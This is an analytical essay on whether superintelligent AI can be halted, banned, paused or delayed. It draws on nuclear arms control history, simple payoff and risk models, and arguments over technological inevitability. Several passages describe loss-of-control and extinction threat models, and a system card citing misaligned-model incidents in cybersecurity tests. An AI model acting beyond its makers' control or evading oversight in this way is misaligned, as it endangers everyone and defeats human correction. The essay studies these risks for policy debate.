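# Whether superintelligent AI can be stopped, and what the campaigns against nuclear weapons show

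## Superintelligence, nuclear weapons and what it means to stop a technology

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. Some campaigners, scientists and legislators want governments to forbid anyone from building it, or at least to pause the work. Others reply that someone will build it whatever governments decide. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for both camps because scientists foresaw the danger early, states built the weapons anyway, and people have campaigned against them ever since.

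The definition above is based on ability. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide prohibition, instead defines the term by power, as AI that outmatches any person, company or nation. That makes superintelligence's danger to nations almost true by definition. A good reason to prefer the definition by ability is that it still requires someone to argue that better thinking would turn into power, and that people could not prevent this.

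A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which describes it more loosely as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI." By Amodei's description, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree and has already begun.

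### How capable AI is in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models available to the public. Chinese companies make the best models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, and these are some months behind the American models. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before the release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

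Eleven days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He worked with Claude to find the proof, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had passed it.

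This is still not superintelligence, which would have to outdo people at nearly everything. The gap shows in AI research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, placed it well below the company's own researchers and engineers. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined version 5.2 later that month and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though with some uncertainty.

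The speed of change is harder to judge than the level. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI's own help. Chan and Huamani note that METR also listed ways it could be wrong. The speed-up might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

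In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to show how the pace of AI progress could double. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on its "effective compute", which is the compute used in training multiplied by a measure of how well the algorithms use it. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

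Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour, because the easy discoveries are made first. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which gives the model some support, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

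Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it relies on a single company's numbers and assumes that nothing will slow the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would, but it also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around the estimated doubling as roughly 1.3 to 3, and progress would compound much more slowly from 1.3 than from 3.

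### The reasons against building it and for building it

Most of the other objections to superintelligence depend on the fear of losing control of it. A state that builds a nuclear weapon owns it, and its scientists need not fear that the weapon will become more capable than they are and act on its own plans. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), draws that contrast and adds that people could learn from an exploded reactor but would get only one attempt at superintelligence. ControlAI holds that no method exists to contain or control such a system, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. Concentrated power is a separate worry. Even if superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted, those owners, whether a company or a government, might have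 no rival able to check them. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who endorses ControlAI's campaign, says that each breakthrough technology has reshaped the balance of power.

The builders expect large gains in science, medicine and security. Amodei predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. As evidence, the companies point to existing models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) credits them with helping defenders to secure critical software, proposing new hypotheses in the life sciences and speeding up the development of therapies. These benefits are real, but they come from systems short of superintelligence, so an opponent can accept them all and still ask why anyone needs to go further. The builders have to answer that the larger gains lie beyond what present models can do.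 That is a projection, as is the forecast of extinction. Experience with current models does not decide between the two, though Anthropic's September system card cited incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### What nuclear weapons are and who has them

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atomic nuclei split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Bomb-makers use either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and little more than one per cent heavier. To separate them, a plant spins uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises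 the concentration of uranium-235, until it reaches around 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor creates it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and workers behind heavy shielding must then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. Either route takes years and a large industrial plant, although one bomb needs only kilograms of the material.

Fissile material therefore limits the size of an arsenal. North Korea has possibly assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A state may also build fewer warheads than its material allows. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads and probably holds about 90, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) by Kristensen, Korda and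 colleagues, a count that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to the start of 2026.

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. At the beginning of 2026 Russia had about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The total, roughly 12,187, is 83 per cent below the 1986 peak of about 70,300. Kristensen and colleagues stress that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, and that the total still declines only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI publishes the same total, but this is not independent confirmation, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda produce both sets of figures. Most governments keep the numbers secret, and the estimates for the smaller arsenals are rough.

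About 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles, available for use. That is about 130 more than a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

### Seven things that "stopping" can mean

People who ask whether anyone can stop superintelligence may have quite different outcomes in mind. The table separates seven of them.

| Kind of stopping | Nuclear example | AI example |
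|---|---|---|
| Preventing a first example: nobody ever builds one | Failed in July 1945, when the United States exploded the first bomb | Superintelligence, which nobody has yet built |
| Banning: a legal prohibition with no fixed end | The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined | The prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI seeks |
| Pausing: a halt for a set time or until a stated condition holds | The American, Soviet and British halt to test explosions, 1958 to 1961 | The six-month halt to training that campaigners requested in 2023 and no leading company observed |
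| Capping: a ceiling on size or number | The United Kingdom's limit of 260 warheads | A ceiling on the compute for training any one model, a proposal |
| Pacing: slower progress without a halt | Sanctions that seem to have hampered Russia's modernisation of its arsenal | Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the improvement of models |
| Denying: keeping the technology from others | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations |
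| Removing: taking away what exists | South Africa's dismantling of its six bombs around 1990 | The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, later reversed |

A ban and a pause can look alike on the day they begin, since a ban may name conditions for lifting it. But a pause for a set time ends on its own, while a ban stays in force until someone repeals it. Capping and pacing also overlap in practice, though a cap sets a level and pacing sets a rate. Capability could still rise under a cap on training compute, because in Cotra's model better algorithms multiply the effect of whatever compute is available. A government that sets its own cap can also raise it. The British government had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. Kristensen and colleagues write that the reduction apparently never happened, and in 2021 the government announced a ceiling of 260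 instead.

Denying access to a technology restrains everyone except its holder. Anthropic keeps Mythos from most customers because the model lacks Fable's safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but the company continues to develop both models.

Removing a technology is a matter of degree, and it is rarely complete. The United States has dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the Cold War began, but it still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from them, more than the number of intact warheads in the world. Withdrawn software is even easier to restore. Government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). The company later brought Fable 5 back, stating on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that "Access to Claude Fable 5 has been restored." The model had continued to exist while customers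 were unable to use it.

Whether superintelligent AI can be stopped depends on what "stopped" means, as the nuclear record shows. Nuclear weapons still exist, but their spread has largely been stopped, since nine states have them and more than 180 do not. The total number of weapons has fallen by five-sixths. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number ready for use has risen for nine years in a row, a period in which a growing majority of states have rejected the weapons. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore each choose accurate evidence that supports their view.

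Whether superintelligent AI can be stopped is a checkable question only if one specifies what is to stop, who is to stop it, for how long, and until what condition. In the Fable 5 episode, a government temporarily stopped public access to one company's model. This is little evidence about whether a state could stop the research behind such a product. The problem depends as much on who does the stopping as on what is stopped. Mowshowitz, who thinks the present course will probably kill everyone, writes, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." A government would need law and enforcement to stop the labs, while labs that chose to stop would mainly need some confidence that their competitors would do the same.

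### A ten-year delay

Suppose the aim is to delay superintelligence by ten years. This aim is modest in one respect, because it allows that someone will build superintelligence in the end. Believing that it will come eventually is therefore consistent with wanting the delay.

A ten-year halt in training frontier models could delay superintelligence by much less than ten years. If factories kept making chips and researchers kept publishing algorithms, companies would resume training from a much better starting point. Something similar happened after the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 with a rapid series of explosions, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb in history.

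What the halt covers therefore matters a great deal. Cotra's figures allow a rough calculation for a halt that covers only the growth of training compute. Let *a* be the old yearly growth from better algorithms and *c* the old growth from more training compute, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. The old pace was *a* + *c*. If overall progress has doubled because algorithms now improve *k* times as fast, then

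2(*a* + *c*) = *ka* + *c*, and so *k* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 for *k* implies that *c* is between 0.5*a* and *a*. If training compute were frozen, *c* would drop to zero and only *ka* would remain. With *k* at 2.5, progress would run at 2.5*a* against an old pace of 1.5*a*, or about 1.7 times as fast. With *k* at 3, it would run at 3*a* against 2*a*, or 1.5 times as fast. Progress would therefore still be faster than it was two years ago for as long as algorithms kept improving at today's rate. That rate might not last long without more compute for experiments, and the calculation is subject to the same doubts as METR's estimate. Still, anyone who wants ten years would probably have to restrain research on algorithms as well as the growth of computing power, and research is much harder to observe from outside.

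A ten-year delay has to be measured from the date on which superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and nobody can observe that date. ControlAI says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and Cotra's naive extrapolation gives 2027. Even if a policy did delay it, it might never be possible to prove that the policy had worked. Forecasts of this kind go wrong even in better-understood fields. In 2020 the US military's Strategic Command and part of the intelligence community projected that Russia's nuclear stockpile would grow significantly over the decade, mainly through short-range weapons. Six years later, Kristensen and colleagues find no public evidence of that increase. If a treaty on such weapons had come into force in 2021, its supporters would very likely have credited it with preventing the increase.

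Finally, a fixed ten-year delay ends whether or not anyone has used the time. If the reason for delay is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the natural end point is when somebody demonstrates that they do. That could take three years or fifty, and it would require agreement on who judges the demonstration.

### A ban that one state ignores

Now suppose that every state but one forbids superintelligence and enforces the prohibition at home. Has the ban failed?

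Nuclear weapons have been only partly stopped. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to build an arsenal, with about 0.5 per cent of the world's warheads. This has put its neighbours in greater danger. But most other states have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty retains much of its value to them.

The value of a partial ban on superintelligence depends on how dangerous one thinks a single attempt would be. As a crude illustration, suppose each project that builds superintelligence has the same independent chance *p* of causing a global catastrophe. With *n* projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 10 per cent, a ban that cuts five projects to one lowers the overall risk from 41 per cent to 10, a large improvement. If *p* is 90 per cent, the same ban lowers the risk only from almost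 100 per cent to 90. Assuming independence tends to overstate the ban's benefit, since projects that share methods would tend to share mistakes, and the first superintelligence might prevent a second. The example still shows why ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence from being created "by anyone, anywhere". For people who think *p* is very high, a ban with even one exception achieves little beyond delay.

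A government that fears concentrated power above all might reasonably prefer no ban to one that some states evade, because a ban that binds every state but one leaves that state without competitors. Its first choice might still be a ban that binds every state.

The effect of a ban also depends on which state stays out. The three companies with the strongest public models are all American, so a ban that the United States ignored would leave the leading developers free to continue. If China stayed out instead, the American companies would stop, and Chinese developers, who are some months behind, would continue with fewer foreign advances to learn from. If the state that stayed out had no advanced AI industry, the ban would act as a delay. Its length would depend on how quickly that state could catch up, and on whether other states sold it chips, let it copy their models or intervened to stop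 it.

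## The argument that superintelligence is inevitable

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He thinks powerful AI is simple to build once enough data and compute exist, and that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies held back, in his view, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could make them stop. The same essay describes AI as a grave danger, so someone can think AI is inevitable and still worry about the result.

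The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is technically possible.
2. Some actor able to build it will always expect to gain by doing so.
3. No authority can restrain every such actor for as long as necessary.
4. So somebody will build it.

Few people in the debate dispute that superintelligence is technically possible. Human brains show that matter can think at a human level. Even Borretti (2026), who argues against inevitability in *On Inevitability*, accepts that engineers can probably improve on evolution, which cannot plan ahead. Nobody knows whether present methods will produce superintelligence, but the serious disagreements are about incentives and restraint.

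### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The general form of the argument predates today's AI companies. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the technological completion conjecture, which concerns technology of every kind, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his view, research priorities affect when and in what order people obtain these capabilities, but not which ones they end up with, because a neglected capability will either turn up by an indirect route or become so easy, as general knowledge advances, that a tiny effort is enough.

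Bostrom's condition covers science and technology as a whole. If a treaty stopped AI research while neuroscience and chip-making continued, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would still predict superintelligence eventually. That should worry anyone who wants a permanent ban, since progress in neighbouring fields would make the ban steadily easier to break. The condition would fail only if nearly all invention ended, which hardly anyone wants.

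Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop no matter how long people tried, or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is therefore assuming what they are trying to prove. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not determine how, or whether, people will use it, but this is less reassuring when the technology might act on its own.

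Other writers rely on trends. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces one argument through decades of futurist writing. The argument is that computer hardware has improved exponentially, that this reflects a wider pattern in technology, and that the pattern will continue until growth is almost impossible to control. A recent example is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But a trend only shows what happened while people were free to keep developing the technology. Borretti also points out that one can extend the same trends to predict several incompatible futures.

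### "Eventually" and "soon"

Borretti's main complaint is that "inevitable" sets no time limit, and over a long enough period almost anything happens. Everyone will die eventually, but nobody treats this as a reason to die today. Borretti suggests specifying a number of years, so that something is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten years.

A simple calculation shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose a worldwide ban is in force, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody evades it and builds superintelligent AI. The ban has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.98<sup>10</sup>), but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Over a thousand years it is practically certain to fail. These figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk fell by a twentieth every year, perhaps because inspectors gained experience, the ban would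 have about a two-in-three chance of never failing.

Some people think superintelligence will eventually be built and want only to delay it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, write in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that eighty years might well be enough. Borretti quotes Soares calling aligned superintelligence (one with the goals its makers intended) "our best bet" for a flourishing future.

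Delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the dangers they are meant to counter. Drago's *Technocalvinism* cites renewable energy as a precedent. Governments and investors funded it before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now can.

If superintelligence is coming soon whatever anyone does, a halt is pointless. People can only make the first system as safe as possible, prepare for the consequences and perhaps try to ensure that the least dangerous builder builds it first. Amodei's January policy was close to this. It would deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, giving democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build more carefully. But the policy works only if governments can delay at least some builders. By September, Amodei was calling for slower improvement of models, so he had evidently softened his judgement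 that slowing is untenable.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they are writing about AI that fully replaces human labour, which is somewhat different from superintelligence. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about, and they end by recruiting engineers to hasten it. But if engineers can hasten it, the date depends on what people do. They also accept that delay may be possible, and they argue against it on the grounds that automation will bring cures and abundance. Someone who expects a catastrophe can reject that argument and still agree with everything they say about the distant future.

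### Who gains by building

The premise that somebody always expects to gain is about incentives, so a simple game can test it. Two states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented. A state that builds alone gains *V* = 10 if it goes well. With probability *p*, it ends in a catastrophe in which everyone loses *L* = 100. If both hold back, each gains *R* = 3 from ordinary AI and a calmer world.

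If a state expects its rival to hold back, holding back is its own best reply when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* < *R*, which means *p* > (*V* − *R*)/(*V* + *L*) = 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent.

Below that figure, each state would rather build even if it trusted its rival completely, while above it a state that trusts its rival has no reason to build. The threshold falls as the loss from a catastrophe grows. It would be 35 per cent for a loss of 10 and about 0.7 per cent for a loss of 1,000.

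Trust may be lacking, however. Say that being beaten by a rival costs 5, and that if both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The average prize in a race that goes well is then (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5. Assume for now that a race is no more dangerous than a single project. With *p* at 10 per cent, the expected results for the state choosing between the rows are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
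|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −14.5 |
| **Build** | −1 | −7.75 |

A state does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against −1) and to build if its rival builds (−7.75 against −14.5). In the second case, the catastrophe threatens both states anyway, and building at least offers a chance of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to, which makes this an assurance game. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by building whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This example becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *p* falls below 6.4 per cent.

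With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back if it is at least 63 per cent confident that its rival will. If *p* rises to 20 per cent, 29 per cent confidence is enough. A state that fears the technology more can therefore hold back with somewhat less trust in its rival, and one that fears it somewhat less can still hold back if it has better ways to check what the rival is doing.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a game with the same structure but different numbers. Each side has ten units of wealth, and building costs one. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides are ruined. Building alone is worth −1 on average, and nobody building is worth 0, so the best policy is to do whatever the other side does. Grace says the numbers are made up, and uses them to show that nobody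 should assume an arms race without looking at the payoffs.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in ability between the two states and some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Their model has four regions. When the perceived harm of losing control is very high, both states pause, and when it is low, both race. The other two regions lie between these. One is an assurance game, and in the other the leader would pause but the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, as American and Chinese developers are. Uncertainty about feasibility encourages restraint, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for prohibition, yet they and their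 colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually say that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, rational states would prefer mutual restraint, because a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The paper adds that a system able to defeat great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and that even if they kept control, a few people would hold enormous power at home.

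Their argument refutes the idea that racing is always best, but the same military advantage makes the race harder to leave. If a state in the example above would lose 50 by being beaten instead of 5, with *p* still at 10 per cent, it should hold back only if it is at least 87 per cent confident that its rival will too.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a race is no more dangerous than one project. If each project carried an independent 10 per cent risk, two would carry a combined risk of 19 per cent, and the outcome if both states built would be worth about −17 to each. That is worse than the −14.5 from holding back while the rival builds, so each state should hold back whatever the other does, and racing would no longer be stable.

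All of this depends on what governments believe *p* to be, whatever its true value. The premise holds if even one capable builder puts *p* low enough, which becomes more likely as the number of potential builders grows. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledge the problem on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and they grant that some state might be reckless enough to try. In the example above, 5 per cent falls just below the threshold. MIRI answers that those odds are badly wrong, that building would be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would not defect. Its case against inevitability therefore depends on persuading governments, or at least enough of them to deter the rest, that *p* is very high.

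Claims that superintelligence is inevitable also affect whether governments build it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable and argued that laws to limit it were neither possible nor desirable. At one hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." In an assurance game, a government that becomes convinced its rival will build superintelligence has good reason to build it too. The prediction could therefore come true because people believed it, although disbelief alone would not make governments hold back.

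### Technologies that people held back

People could have pursued some technologies but mostly have not, which challenges the premise that nobody can restrain every builder. Human reproductive cloning is the usual example. Grace observes that countries with little else in common have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on embryos that became babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

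Grace's long list includes vaccines against strep A bacteria. US regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The researchers who first learned to splice DNA between organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by rules that prohibited certain experiments. Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people suppose, even where nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

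Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has tried to study such cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports on three:

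- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it. American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Some countries forgo tens of billions of dollars a year.
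- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial for a covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials.

The mechanisms are fairly ordinary. Regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. A company that openly defied the norms of scientists and the public would be ruined. Holding back deployment also slows development. Nuclear plants, for example, were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, until opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants and gave engineers fewer chances to learn.

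AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its findings cannot show how often restraint happens. They do show that it sometimes happens despite very large potential benefits, which refutes the idea that valuable technologies always get built. The biggest weakness in this evidence, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. If most of the trillions from geoengineering would have gone to the world at large, no single actor was giving up trillions by holding back.

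### The reply that superintelligence is a bigger prize

Barnett and colleagues exploit this weakness by arguing that restraint is easy when a substitute exists, as coal and gas did for nuclear power. They accept cloning as a counterexample but say that it would take decades or even centuries to give a country a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They argue that the proper test is a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and that attempts to prevent such technologies fail. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries developed despite international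 efforts to stop them, although most states never did.

People who think superintelligence is inevitable also point to simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. If one inventor gives up, another usually makes the same discovery soon after. This is strong evidence against relying on the conscience of a single scientist or company, but weaker evidence against a law that binds everyone, since all four inventors were free to try.

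Drago replies that the claim has narrowed. At first it was that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but now it covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. If any technology that people decline is by definition not decisive, no evidence could count against the theory. This is a fair warning, but one could test the theory by estimating a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether people will adopt it. That is difficult because restraint stops people from finding out what a technology was worth. Geoengineering, for example, remains unproven partly because its opponents blocked experiments.

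Drago's historical counterexample is that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, which suggests that useful inventions do not always spread when people know of them. But the Spanish conquest then brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so the example also shows that a society can decline a technology for centuries and still have little say once a competitor arrives with it.

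The better answer to Barnett and colleagues is that an advantage counts only if the builder survives to enjoy it. Grace compares a superintelligence that would destroy its makers to a useless machine, which there is no economic pressure to build, although somebody might build it by mistake. So a larger prize makes restraint less likely only to the extent that builders expect to control what they build, and the argument again depends on their estimates of *p*.

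Unlike cloning, AI offers large profits at each step, which supports the argument that superintelligence is inevitable. A reply to *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a newcomer's question on the forum LessWrong, states that each more powerful system brings enormous financial rewards "right up to the point of extinction." Builders need not want superintelligence to keep moving towards it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another of MIRI's pages, proposes that people keep today's chatbots and that medical AI continue under supervision. People would then lose less under a ban, but companies would still give up the profits from each general model they could have built next. Companies can capture those profits much more easily than they can capture the benefits of a cooler planet.

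### Restraint for as long as necessary

Even if a small community has maintained a norm of restraint for decades, one respected dissenter can end it. According to AI Impacts, the taboo on geoengineering research ended when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

Restraint also has to meet a higher standard for superintelligence because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, a single superintelligence could pose a global risk. A second nuclear power station only roughly doubles the waste, and one scientist who edits embryos does not endanger everybody else. On the most pessimistic view, restraint as good as that on human gene editing would count as a failure, because someone did it once.

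But there are still very few potential builders. Borretti asks how something inevitable can depend on a couple of companies in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly. That understates the number of companies near the frontier, especially in China, but not by much. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues that because advanced AI needs specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, governments could stop it by getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them. He thinks the barriers are political rather than technical, and that governments might show more will than they did over nuclear proliferation, because nobody has superintelligence yet.

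The defenders of inevitability partly support Krueger on this. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Amodei writes that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from data and compute. If capability follows compute that closely, whoever controls compute has a lot of control over capability. Amodei would presumably answer that the democracies have a motive to deny chips to China but not to limit their own supply.

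It is uncertain whether China would "keep going" after a Western halt. A commentary in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent "the reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules." The commentary does not commit Beijing to anything, but it fits poorly with the assumption that only Western governments see a danger. Amodei also describes a world with no enforcement mechanism, whereas MIRI proposes one for states that refuse to join a halt. A coalition of great powers would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and use military force as a last resort. Such a coalition might still fail to detect an attempt in time.

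AI development becomes harder to restrain over time unless the people restraining it can also slow the spread of better methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After ten years, a project that only a handful of companies can afford today would need about a thousandth of the compute, and hundreds of organisations might have enough. The people enforcing a ban, who began by monitoring a few enormous data centres, would then have to monitor a great many ordinary ones.

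## Why a sound argument against building may change nothing

If superintelligence is not inevitable, people's decisions can prevent it, so it is worth arguing about what they should decide. But it is easy to confuse three claims, none of which implies another: that superintelligence should not exist, that it never will exist, and that a particular person or state should refuse to build it.

What happens is often not what should happen. The long delay of the strep A vaccine shows that a technology's absence does not prove people are better off without it. Superintelligence, too, might never arrive simply because it is too hard to build.

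Whether superintelligence should or will exist does not settle what a particular person should do. Someone who thinks it should never exist might still join an AI company to make its models safer. A careless company should refuse to build superintelligence even if a careful one could build it to everyone's benefit. If superintelligence is impossible, a researcher who attempts it may waste a career but does no great harm. A builder who refuses does not stop the others.

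### What "ought implies can" rules out

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On this view, a government that cannot prevent superintelligence has no duty to prevent it, though it may have a duty to try. The political philosopher David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, nobody has the ability to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, though anyone might do it by luck. Similarly, a researcher can resign from an AI company but cannot stop superintelligence by resigning, even if the resignation might, with luck, set off events that did stop it.

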